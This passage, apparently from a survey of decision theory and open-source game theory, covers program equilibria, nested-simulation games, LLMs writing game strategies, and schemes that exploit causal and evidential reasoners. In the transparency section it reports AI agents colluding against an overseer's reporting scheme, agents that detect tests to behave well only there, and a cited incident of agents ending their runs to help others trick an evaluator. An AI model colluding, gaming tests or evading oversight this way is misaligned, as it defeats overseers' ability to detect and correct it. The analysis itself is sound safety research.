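4. By the theorem's assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So if L is provable, then P.
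5. The conclusion of step 4 is L itself. The reasoning so far can be carried out within arithmetic, so L is provable.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together prove P.

Now let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If P is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate. This follows from their code, so one can prove in arithmetic that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, so each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

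The same argument does not show that two FairBots defect, because FairBot defects when its search fails, not when it finds a proof of defection. CupodBot uses the reverse rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more trusting, because a proof that they defect would make them defect, and by Löb's theorem it follows that they do.

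A real program can't search for proofs forever, so DupocBot, a version of FairBot, considers only proofs up to a fixed length. Two DupocBots also cooperate if that limit is high enough, but nobody has calculated how high it must be. *Math for AI safety* lists this as an open problem.

Duclaux and colleagues formalized the theory of such bounded programs in about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the code. One new result is that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and the same swap turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions, and since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

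Duclaux and colleagues also considered a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". They showed that it defects against everyone, correcting an earlier claim that it would cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates. A proof of the statement would make the program defect, so "I cooperate" would be false, and a conditional with a false first half counts as true. Because a proof of the statement would make it true, Löb's theorem implies that it is provable, so the program defects.

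FairBot also gets only 3 against a program that always cooperates, when it could safely defect and get 5. PrudentBot is designed to fix this by cooperating only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. If the opponent defects only because its own search for a proof fails, PrudentBot has to prove that the search fails, which may take a longer proof than the search itself allowed. Whether two bounded PrudentBots with the same limit cooperate depends on an unsolved problem about the length of such proofs.

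### Simulations inside simulations

A program can also cooperate by simulating what its opponent does against it and then doing the same. If both programs always do this, they simulate each other forever. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld proposed a fix in which the program cooperates outright with a small probability and simulates its opponent the rest of the time. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations lasts about 20 levels on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every program above it copies that choice. A player who submitted a program that always defects would get 5 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.2, compared with 3 for cooperating.

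Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, analyse games in which the agents watch a shared simulation of themselves playing the same game before they choose. A single simulation does not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because agents who have watched it know that they are real and that nobody will base a later choice on what they do.

The result changes if the simulated agents also watch a simulation, whose agents watch another, and so on. At each level, there is a 1% chance that the device won't run another simulation, so the chain eventually ends. An agent can no longer tell whether it is real. Suppose both agents cooperate if every simulation they have seen shows cooperation, and defect otherwise. An agent that has seen only cooperation has a 1% chance of being real. If it is real, it gets 5 by defecting. If it is simulated, the real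 agents will see its defection, defect too, and get 1 each. Defecting therefore yields an average of 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. This argument assumes that a simulated agent cares only about what happens in reality, but the agent doesn't need to accept evidential or functional decision theory, because its choice causally affects the real agents.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game of nested simulations is strategically equivalent to repeating the original game, with the deepest simulation as the first round. It therefore has the same wide range of equilibria as a repeated game, including unfair ones. For example, one agent might threaten to defect forever unless the other lets itself be betrayed whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect people to use the simulation device only if everyone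 hopes to gain, since each player has to hand its decision to an agent that the device can simulate.

The device needs an uncertain stopping point. If everyone knew that it ran at most four simulations, agents who had seen four would know they were real and would defect. Agents one level down would expect this and defect too, and so on until no one cooperated.

The agents must also be unable to tell simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues think this is easy to arrange in some cases. Two donors could each give a trusted third party a program that reads a list of numbers and outputs a donation, and nothing in the list would reveal whether the donation is real. It would be much harder if the agents had to log into their owners' bank accounts, because the simulation would then have to imitate the banks' websites convincingly.

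### Language models as players

Logicians used to write the programs for these games, but language models can now do it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand such programs. They gave the models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden and 84% when random strings replaced every name in the code. Mistral Small was right 40% of the time when it answered immediately and 80% when it reasoned step by step. Strategies that used randomness were harder to judge.

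The scores are best read as a lower limit for today's models, which are well ahead of the ones tested. The tested models would also have been barely good enough for the trust game. If 88% of the robots that a model labelled cooperative did cooperate, trusting them would earn Alice 5.6 on average, instead of the 20 she would earn if they all did.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds of a game, after which the agents saw each other's code and results and could rewrite their programs. This process ran for ten generations. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains one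 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but did not outscore them by much. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defensive code and lost only moderately to the others. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the scores to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. Score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game, while in the prisoner's dilemma a population of cooperators and a population of deceivers were each stable.

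The experiment provides little evidence about whether reading code creates cooperation. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first generation and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on variants of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move and works well even when players cannot see each other's code. A one-round game would be a better test, because the opponent's code would be the only thing to respond to.

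### How much transparency is enough?

Duclaux and colleagues tested how partial knowledge of an opponent affects cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, using a library of eight programs that includes DupocBot and CupodBot. They represent partial knowledge as a probability distribution over possible opponents. A program cooperates if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with reaches a threshold called its caution. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the partial knowledge removes.

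Full transparency allows equilibria in which everyone cooperates, others in which everyone defects, and one with partial cooperation. DupocBot appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium. When Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which successful programs spread, every population ended up cooperating.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. At a caution of 80%, both players defected in every equilibrium when transparency was 47%. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution of 50%, the threshold was 14% for information about how programs behave and 7% for information about how their code looks. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

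The exact thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on an assumption about the unsolved problem that affects PrudentBot. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

A theorem in the same paper shows why some information about an opponent is useless. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes a different action, the pure-strategy equilibria of the program game have the same outcomes as those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore defect. Tests of an AI agent have the same problem if the agent can recognise them, because an agent that behaves well in every test and badly elsewhere gets the same results as one that always behaves well.

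### Cooperation against someone else

Cooperation between two players may harm a third party. If two shops use pricing programs that can read each other, for example, the shops may cooperate by charging their customers high prices.

Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI agents assigned to check one another. Suppose two agents have both broken a rule, and an overseer rewards each for reporting the other. If both stay silent, each gets 2, and if both report, each gets 0. If only one reports, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the overseer wants the agents to defect. Agents that know nothing about each other will defect, but two DupocBots that can read each other's code will both stay silent. *Math for AI safety* warns that humans might be unable to detect such collusion.

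AI agents have already worked together to trick an evaluator. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Transparency may not have caused this cooperation, since agents pursuing the same goal might help each other without being able to predict one another.

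An overseer can avoid some of the danger by letting people examine the agents but not letting the agents examine each other. The theorem about replacement programs suggests that confidential reporting would also help. If an agent can report its partner without any visible difference in its code or behaviour, the partner cannot make its own silence conditional on the agent staying silent.

Both measures are harder to apply to copies of the same model, which may know a lot about each other without seeing any code. In the experiments with less cautious programs, removing 7% of the uncertainty was enough for full cooperation, and two copies that recognise each other could start with well over 7% already removed.

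## Can a predictor take money from a causal reasoner?

A trader who can run a copy of a customer's buying program can forecast what the program will buy. Causal decision theory tells the program to treat that forecast as fixed. In Newcomb's problem, this probably costs causal reasoners $1 million, but nobody takes money from them, since they still leave with at least $1,000. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes offers that exploit causal reasoners in the strict sense, because they lose money to the predictor when they could have walked away without loss. Newcomb's problem may never arise in practice, but people who can predict causal reasoners have a financial reason to make these offers.

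### The Adversarial Offer

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows all this. The buyer's gains in dollars are:

| | Seller predicted box 1 | Seller predicted box 2 | Seller predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
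| **Buy box 1** | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Buy box 2** | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| **Buy nothing** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whichever box the buyer chooses, there is a 75% chance that the seller foresaw the choice and left that box empty. The buyer therefore loses 25 cents on average (0.25 × $3 − $1). An evidential reasoner does this calculation and buys nothing.

A causal reasoner uses its probabilities for what the seller predicted, without adjusting them for its own choice. Let these be p₁ for box 1, p₂ for box 2 and p₀ for neither. Then:

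Chance that box 1 is full = p₀ + p₂

Chance that box 2 is full = p₀ + p₁

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two chances add up to 1 + p₀, and at least one of them must be 50% or more. The causal reasoner expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box, so it buys. Once it has paid, it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty and that its expected value is only 75 cents.

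If the seller never predicts that the buyer will decline, the offer amounts to a game of matching pennies, with the seller as Matcher and the buyer as Mismatcher. The stakes favour the buyer, who wins $2 if the seller guesses wrong and loses $1 if the seller guesses right. A causal reasoner accepts these stakes even when the seller usually guesses right.

With a $3 prize, the seller profits only if she is right more than two thirds of the time, but a less accurate seller can offer a smaller prize. If her accuracy is a and the prize is X dollars, she pays out (1 − a)X on average for each $1 box she sells, so she profits when X is below 1/(1 − a). The causal reasoner buys whenever X is above 2. For any accuracy above 50%, there is a prize that meets both conditions. At 60%, for example, a prize of $2.25 earns the seller an average of 10 cents a sale. At 51%, a prize of $2.02 earns her about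 1 cent.

### Paying to avoid the offer

The loss of 25 cents is an average, and causal and evidential theorists disagree about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a stage that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. The buyer cannot commit on Monday to refusing the boxes on Tuesday.

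A causal reasoner knows on Monday that it will buy a box on Tuesday, so it expects that box to be empty 75% of the time. It pays 20 cents on Monday to avoid an average loss of 25 cents. This loses it 20 cents for certain, when it could have kept its money by declining both offers. An evidential reasoner who knew on Monday that it would reason causally on Tuesday would also pay, so the problem lies in how the buyer reasons on Tuesday.

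A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees the customer a loss. Some philosophers think it shows that the customer is irrational only if the bookmaker knows no more than the customer does. Oesterheld and Conitzer meet this condition by having a third party make the prediction and fill the boxes, which the seller then offers without looking inside.

A causal reasoner also changes its mind in Newcomb's problem, where it would pay to commit to taking one box before the prediction but takes both afterwards. That change is easier to defend because the reasoner can no longer influence the prediction once it has been made. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, and the reasoner evaluates the same purchase differently only because the choice is no longer in the future.

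There are two objections to defending causal decision theory by saying that it was never meant for cases like the Adversarial Offer. The offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causal theorists use to argue for their theory, and predictable agents, such as programs, also need a theory that works for them.

### A game the agent never leaves

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, devised a similar game with repeated rounds. In each round, the agent says "zero" or "one", or leaves. If its number matches a predictor's forecast, it loses 1 and the game continues. If the number differs, it wins 3 and the game ends. A causal reasoner always thinks at least one of the two numbers has a 50% or greater chance of differing from the forecast. It values saying that number at no less than 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, so it plays. Against a perfect predictor, it loses 1 every round and never leaves.

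This holds even if the agent remembers losing to the predictor's correct forecasts a thousand times and believes that the predictor forecasts everyone else perfectly. The causal formula uses only the probability of each forecast, and if two probabilities add up to 1, at least one must be one half or more.

This calculation covers only the next round. An agent that expected to lose more than 2 in later rounds would leave now. But an agent that plans to leave after the next round expects no later losses, so playing once more looks worthwhile. If it makes the same plan every round, it will also play forever.

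### Tossing a coin

The seller can profit only if she can predict which box the buyer will choose. If the buyer chooses by flipping a fair coin whose outcome she cannot predict, the chosen box is full at least half the time, and the buyer gains at least 50 cents on average instead of losing 25.

But causal decision theory gives the buyer no reason to prefer tossing the coin. The value of the toss is the average of the two boxes' values, which cannot be higher than the value of the better box. A causal reasoner is willing to toss only if the boxes seem equally good, and even then it may choose by a fixed rule instead, such as alphabetical order. The seller can then predict its choice as before.

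The seller can also punish coin-tossing by emptying both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin. Tossing then causes a loss of $1, so a causal reasoner picks a box without the coin and again loses 25 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that detecting randomisation, perhaps from brain activity, is at least as realistic as predicting a choice. Punishing a toss that the seller only predicts is less reliable, because a buyer who thinks she expects a toss will believe that both boxes are probably empty and keep its money.

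Even if the predictor punishes coin tosses, the buyer's losses in the Adversarial Offer are still voluntary, because the buyer can avoid any penalty by declining to buy. This is a reply to the objection that punishing coin tosses is unfair because every theory does badly if others penalise its followers. A predictor could, for example, just as easily fine anyone who used evidential decision theory.

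Some agents cannot be unpredictable. A seller who has the source code of a program that makes no random choices can run it and see which box it buys, including how it breaks ties. If following causal decision theory required being unpredictable, no such program could follow it. People may be harder to predict, especially if someone who wavers until time runs out ends up choosing more or less at random, as Neal argues about Newcomb insurance. But they are safe only if the seller can predict them no better than chance, because she can adjust the prize to profit from even a small advantage.

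### No ratifiable choice

A causal reasoner might accept only ratifiable choices, meaning those that still look best once it knows it will make them. Without private randomness, none of the three options qualifies. A buyer who knows it will buy box 1 would rather have box 2, and vice versa. If it knows it will buy nothing, there is at least a 75% chance that both boxes are full, so buying either one has an expected gain of at least 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25.

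If the buyer can toss a coin whose outcome the seller can't predict, an even split between the boxes is ratifiable, and the buyer gains on average. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss, this option isn't ratifiable either, because a buyer who knows it will toss the coin expects both boxes to be empty and would rather keep its dollar.

A causal reasoner that deliberates until it is evenly split can also lose money on side bets. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* credits Yudkowsky with an example in which a man choosing between the two cities can buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. After deliberating, he thinks he has an even chance of survival, so he expects to gain $4.50 by buying the ticket. If Death can foresee where he will end up 99% of the time, the ticket is worth only 11 cents.

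### Choosing a plan in advance

In the two-stage offer, a causal reasoner might choose a plan on Monday and stick to it on Tuesday. It could pay the 20 cents, buy box 1, buy box 2 or buy nothing. Buying nothing is certain to beat paying, so the reasoner turns down the Monday offer. But the seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the reasoner thinks one of the boxes is worth at least 50 cents. It therefore plans to buy that box, and loses 25 cents on average instead of the certain 20 cents.

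The reasoner also avoids this loss if it follows the plan it would have chosen on Saturday, before the prediction. On Saturday, it would have seen that planning to buy a particular box makes the seller likely to leave that box empty. The updateless theories on the policy view work this way.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a causal theorist who wants to use plans has trouble saying when the agent should choose them. Suppose an agent makes a trivial choice on Thursday, such as whether to eat a peppermint. A predictor scans its brain on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the agent follows the plan it would have chosen at its first decision, it takes one box. Without the peppermint choice, its first decision would come after the scan, and it would take both boxes. It is also unclear whether the buyer's plan includes his wife's choice if she decides whether to pay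 the 20 cents from their joint account.

### Preparing for the worst prediction

A maxmin reasoner, which considers a set of probability distributions and judges each action by its worst expected value across them, can refuse the Adversarial Offer. Suppose box 1 is 75% likely to be empty on one distribution in its set, and box 2 is 75% likely to be empty on another. Each box then has a worst-case value of −25 cents, so the reasoner buys nothing. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor expected. If it has a private coin and the seller does not punish its use, it has a reason to buy whichever box the coin selects, since this is worth at least 50 cents on every distribution.

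This protection depends on which distributions the reasoner considers, and the maxmin rule does not determine them. If the reasoner thinks each box has between a 40% and a 60% chance of being full, it expects a profit of at least 0.4 × $3 − $1 = $0.20 from buying a box, so it buys. It refuses both boxes only if, for each box, it considers a distribution in which that box has less than a one-third chance of being full.

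### Does the theory recommend the loss?

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that causal decision theory recommends buying a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer evaluates the boxes using the beliefs it had before deliberating. Schwarz prefers a version of the theory in which an option must still be best at the moment of choice, after leaning towards it has changed the buyer's beliefs. No option passes this test, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller cannot predict how the indecision will end, the buyer profits on average, while an evidential reasoner gains nothing. The buyer also has no reason to pay the 20 cents on Monday.

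If the seller can predict how the indecision will end, there is no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. Schwarz suggests that buying nothing may still be better than buying a box, or that rationality may neither permit nor forbid any option here. On either view, a person who pays on Monday is guarding against a foolish purchase that the theory does not recommend, so the theory is not to blame for the loss. This defense is less useful to someone writing a program, because the program has to do something on Tuesday even if no option is rational.

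Schwarz finds a case of Gallow's more puzzling. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has put $0 in the box it expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box and a debt of $100 in the remaining one. If the agent takes A, it can end up only with A or B, and in either case B should be worth $100 more than A. A causal reasoner therefore swaps. But the predictor foresaw the swap and put $0 in B, so the reasoner ends up $60 poorer, while an evidential reasoner keeps A and breaks even.

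Schwarz replies that the set-up favours evidential reasoners, as Newcomb's problem does. The box that a causal reasoner first takes already contains a debt of $100, so swapping saves the reasoner $40. This reply is consistent, but it will mostly persuade people who already accept the causal answer to "Why ain'cha rich?"

### Dicing with Death

Ahmed's 2014 case Dicing with Death modifies Death in Damascus by letting the agent pay a small fee to choose a city by tossing a coin whose outcome Death cannot foresee. Ahmed thinks the agent clearly should pay. A causal reasoner refuses, however small the fee, because one of the two cities always seems to offer at least as good a chance of survival for free.

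In *Dicing with death*, Schwarz replies that an agent who deliberates properly will end up undecided between the cities, and that how well it then does depends on what Death can foresee. If survival is worth 10, death is worth 0 and the fee is 1, the average payoffs are:

| Death can foresee | Undecided causal reasoner | Evidential reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how the indecision ends | 5 | 4 |
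| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how the indecision ends | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The evidential reasoner does better only in the third case, which is the one Ahmed has in mind. Schwarz argues that causal decision theory does not recommend indecision there. An undecided agent would be sure of meeting Death, so going to either city or tossing the coin would look better. But an agent sure of tossing the coin would think Death equally likely to be in either city, and could get the same chance of survival for free by riding to Aleppo. No choice is stable, though by one measure the decision to toss is the best.

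In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu doubts that the third case is possible. Death might study the agent's past behaviour, but the agent has never faced such a choice before. Death might instead simulate the agent's reasoning, but that would only reproduce the even split, without revealing how the agent then picks a city. This doubt is reasonable for people but has less force for a program that breaks ties by a fixed rule, since a simulation can include the rule.

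Lu also argues that people favour the coin because they confuse two situations. In the first, a goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties by watching the striker's muscles at the moment of the kick. The striker has a gadget that makes the direction of the kick random, but it gives a small electric shock that leaves a scar. The striker should use it, and causal decision theory agrees, because the goalkeeper has not yet made a prediction. In the second, the goalkeeper decides where to dive when the striker walks onto the pitch, and then shuts his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget is pointless in this case. But if this goalkeeper saves 99% of ordinary penalties and only half of the random ones, strikers who use the gadget score 50 times as often. Lu's doubt that anyone could have such a record is more convincing than the claim that a striker should ignore the record.

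### The Frustrater and Two Rooms

A related problem includes a safe option. In the Frustrater, from Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, an agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has divided $100 between the boxes according to what it expected:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take A** | $0 | $100 | $50 |
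| **Take B** | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| **Take envelope** | $40 | $40 | $40 |

The causal values of A and B always add up to $100, so at least one is $50 or more. A causal reasoner therefore never takes the envelope, which is certain to hold $40, and usually leaves with nothing. It has given up a guaranteed $40, though it has not paid anyone.

Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* adds an earlier choice in a version called Two Rooms or Two Doors. The agent first chooses between a room where it gets $35 and a second room where it faces the Frustrater. An agent who knows that it always follows causal decision theory expects to pick an empty box in the second room, so it takes the $35, although it could have got a certain $40 there. The predictor does not need to be nearly perfect for this to happen. If the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the predictor expected A, a 40% chance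 that it expected B and a 20% chance that it expected the envelope, and expects to pick the full box only one time in five when there is one, the second room has an expected value of $26, which is still less than $35.

Spencer thinks a sequence of choices can lead to an avoidable loss without being irrational. In a variant of Newcomb insurance, a causal reasoner can end up with a certain loss of $15 even though another plan guarantees a gain of $25. Spencer compares this to a prisoner's dilemma between the agent's earlier and later selves, each choosing well given its own beliefs.

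Two Rooms has no such conflict, because both selves value every plan that goes through the second room at more than $35. Spencer thinks the agent's mistake is that it has to protect itself from its own way of choosing. A perfectly rational agent would never need to, so it should always prefer a decision in which some option guarantees $40 to one in which every option yields $35. A causal reasoner that chose a whole plan in advance would satisfy this principle here, but only by entering the second room to take one of the boxes, and that box would probably be empty.

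Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, explains the appeal of the envelope as ordinary risk aversion. On a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, an agent starts with the worst result an option can have, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by a weight. The weight is a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. A risk-averse agent might use r(p) = p², so that a 50% chance counts as only 25%. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected the envelope and a 25% chance for each box. It values box A at:

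0 + 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = $31.25

Box B is worth the same, so the agent takes the envelope. In Two Rooms, an agent that is sure it will take the envelope also enters the second room.

The defence is weaker if the agent deliberates until its beliefs settle. Solomon calculates that if the predictor is right 90% of the time, such an agent becomes about 85% likely to take the envelope and 7% likely to take each box. Under the same risk-averse rule, those odds make the second room worth only about $30, so the agent would take the $35 after all.

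Solomon acknowledges that risk aversion does not help in Dicing with Death, where the coin is as risky as either city. Risk aversion offers partial protection against the Adversarial Offer. A buyer with r(p) = p² who thinks each box is 50% likely to be full values a box at −$1 + $3 × 0.25 = −$0.25, and refuses. But a seller who is right more than 75% of the time can raise the prize above $4, which is enough for this buyer to accept, and still make a profit. At 80% accuracy, for instance, a prize of $4.50 would earn the seller an average of 10 cents a sale.

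Many people want to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater, as Spencer and Wells do. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer show how hard it is to find a theory that recommends both. They change the Frustrater by doubling the money in the boxes and adding the option of paying $20 for the envelope. A second predictor has put an extra $40 in the envelope and in each box if it expected the agent to pay. Someone with both intuitions should take the envelope without paying. But evidential decision theory recommends paying, causal decision theory recommends a box, and no weighted average of the two theories' values favours the free envelope.

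### Taking money from evidential reasoners

Evidential reasoners refuse the Adversarial Offer but are vulnerable to other schemes. For example, when they receive the termite letter, they pay $1,000 for the good news that the house has no termites. People call this scheme XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of two". In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the word "blackmail" because it normally means something else.

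Soares and Fallenstein describe a version with a wealthy AI trading agent. A researcher who can read the agent's source code predicts whether it would pay $100 million if it received a certain message. The researcher sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will not pay. An evidential agent pays for the same reason the homeowner does.

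The sender of such a message does not have to predict perfectly. Suppose 1% of houses have termites, which cost $1 million, and the sender is right 60% of the time about both payers and refusers. If the letter honestly states what the sender predicted, the chance of termites is 0.7% given that the recipient pays and 1.5% given that it refuses. An evidential reasoner values that difference at about $8,200, so it pays the $1,000.

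Evidential theorists have a standard defence for similar cases, such as the lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. A person who notices a craving to smoke already has evidence of the lesion, so smoking adds no more. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that this defence fails when the correlation is perfect, as it is with the letter from a perfect predictor. Ratifiability does not help either, because an owner who knows she will pay still prefers to pay, as Yudkowsky and Soares note. *Achilles Heels* also suggests that an adversary could control an AI system's behaviour by using training data to make it believe that a bad decision is correlated with a good outcome.

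Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs a set of bets on which an evidential reasoner is sure to lose. Beauty wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory on Tuesday of having woken before. One fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, Beauty can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin lands "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if it landed "opposite". If she accepts every bet, her results are:

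| | Second coin: grey | Second coin: opposite |
|---|---|---|
| **First bet** | +22 | −20 |
| **Later bets** | −24 | +9 and +9 |
| **Total** | −2 | −2 |

The first bet gains 1 on average, so everyone accepts it. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. It could be Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room. These three cases are equally likely, so the chance of "opposite" is 2/3. A causal reasoner expects the second bet to return 2/3 × 33 = 22, which is less than its price of 24, so she refuses. An evidential reasoner takes accepting in the white room as evidence that she also accepts in the black one, since the two situations mirror each other. She expects to gain 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she accepts.

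Her calculation includes the black room only when accepting there makes money. Accepting there loses money if a grey room follows, but when she wakes in a white room, she already knows that sequence did not occur. An updateless reasoner refuses the later bets because, judged from before the experiment, always accepting them loses 3 on average. The bookmaker needs no information that Beauty lacks. The scheme does not depend on memory loss either, since it also works on two people who think alike, sit in separate rooms and share a bank account. Conitzer notes, however, that it does not apply when the agent's choice is evidence only about its surroundings, such as what a predictor has done.

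*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes an evidential reasoner who pays to receive more bad news. He is a prisoner whose captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. He sees a light in each of two rounds, and his memory is erased after each. The light is red 90% of the time after tails and 10% of the time after heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice on seeing red.

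A prisoner who never pays sees an average of 1.8 red lights after tails and 0.2 after heads, so a red light means a 90% chance of torture. One who always pays sees 1.89 after tails and 0.29 after heads, which lowers the chance to about 87%. An evidential reasoner prefers the lower chance and pays, although the coin has already landed. Prisoners who pay are tortured exactly as often as those who refuse, and they end up with less money, so here the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection applies to the evidential reasoner.

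## How unpredictable people and language models are in practice

A striker can safely publish a 60:40 mix, and a buyer who picks a box at random cannot be exploited by the Adversarial Offer, but only if each chooses with the right odds and without a pattern. This is hard for people to do in their heads, and for language models too.

### People in the laboratory and on the court

Barry O'Neill tested how well people randomize in 1987 with a card game. Each player secretly chose an ace, a two, a three or a joker. The first player won if both chose jokers or if they chose different non-joker cards, and the second player won otherwise. In equilibrium, both choose the joker 40% of the time and each of the other cards 20% of the time. Over 105 rounds, the players as a group came close to these figures. But James Brown and Robert Rosenthal re-examined the data in 1990 and found that many players'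 choices depended on earlier rounds, which an attentive opponent could have exploited. Foster notes that in laboratory games the totals often approach equilibrium while individuals depart from it.

Overall choice frequencies can also be far from equilibrium. In Goeree and Holt's asymmetric matching pennies, 96% of the people in Row's position chose Top when k was 8, compared with 50% in equilibrium. A predictable habit hurts a player only if opponents notice it and respond, and about 16% of the people in Column's position still chose Left. Top therefore earned 8 × 0.16 + 0.84 = 2.12 on average, more than the 1.875 that Row expects in equilibrium.

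Professional athletes have more practice and more at stake. In equilibrium, a tennis player's serves to each side should win equally often, just as the striker's shots should. Mark Walker and John Wooders found in 2001 that this roughly held in ten top-level matches, although the servers switched sides too often. Pierre-André Chiappori and colleagues (2002) and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2003) also found that penalty kicks came close to equilibrium, and Palacios-Huerta found no pattern from one kick to the next. Penalty takers may find it easier to avoid patterns because weeks can pass between their kicks.

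Ten matches are too few to distinguish equilibrium play from play that is only close to it. Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Wooders later examined almost half a million serves. Men's win rates fitted the theory closely, and women's somewhat less closely. Higher-ranked players came closer to the theory than lower-ranked ones.

Professional footballers' skill at being unpredictable may not carry over to unfamiliar games. Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported in 2008 that footballers played close to equilibrium in the laboratory. Wooders re-analysed their data in 2010 and found that players who overused an action in the first half of the experiment tended to underuse it in the second. This kept their overall frequencies roughly at equilibrium, but a good predictor could exploit the pattern.

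### Unpredictability in a fight

*On Being Unpredictable and Winning* (De Dreu, Gross and colleagues, 2024) studies a contest in which an attacker and a defender each start with 10 points and secretly decide how many to spend on fighting. If the attacker spends more than the defender, the attacker takes whatever the defender has left. Otherwise, both keep what they did not spend. In equilibrium, the attacker spends nothing 40% of the time and between 1 and 6 points the rest of the time. On average, the attacker ends with 10 points, the same as if it never attacked, and the defender ends with 4.

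In nine experiments with 650 participants, people varied their spending from round to round, especially when attacking. In another study of 200 people, this variation made a player's next move harder to predict, particularly when it came from occasional extreme spending. Such spending makes no sense for an attacker who wants points, since one who spends all 10 can win back at most 10. De Dreu and colleagues conclude that attackers are unpredictable because they want to win no matter how much they spend, and that this leaves both sides with less. Two studies, of 27 and 106 people, linked the attackers' variability to their testosterone levels before the contest.

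### Six language models play matching pennies

Language models seem better placed than people to randomise, because they generate text by drawing each word or part of a word from a probability distribution. In November 2026, Foster tested six models. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash run on their developers' servers, while anyone can download Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. None is its developer's most capable model.

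The experiment tested separately how models choose a mix and how they carry one out. In the first task, the models played Goeree and Holt's game in both roles, with k at 2, 4 and 8 and a fresh conversation for each decision. The second task had no opponent. The models only had to choose between two letters, picking one of them with a stated probability, which ranged from 1% to 99% across questions. Foster asked each question many times, varying the letters and the order of the options in case a model favoured a particular letter or whichever option came first.

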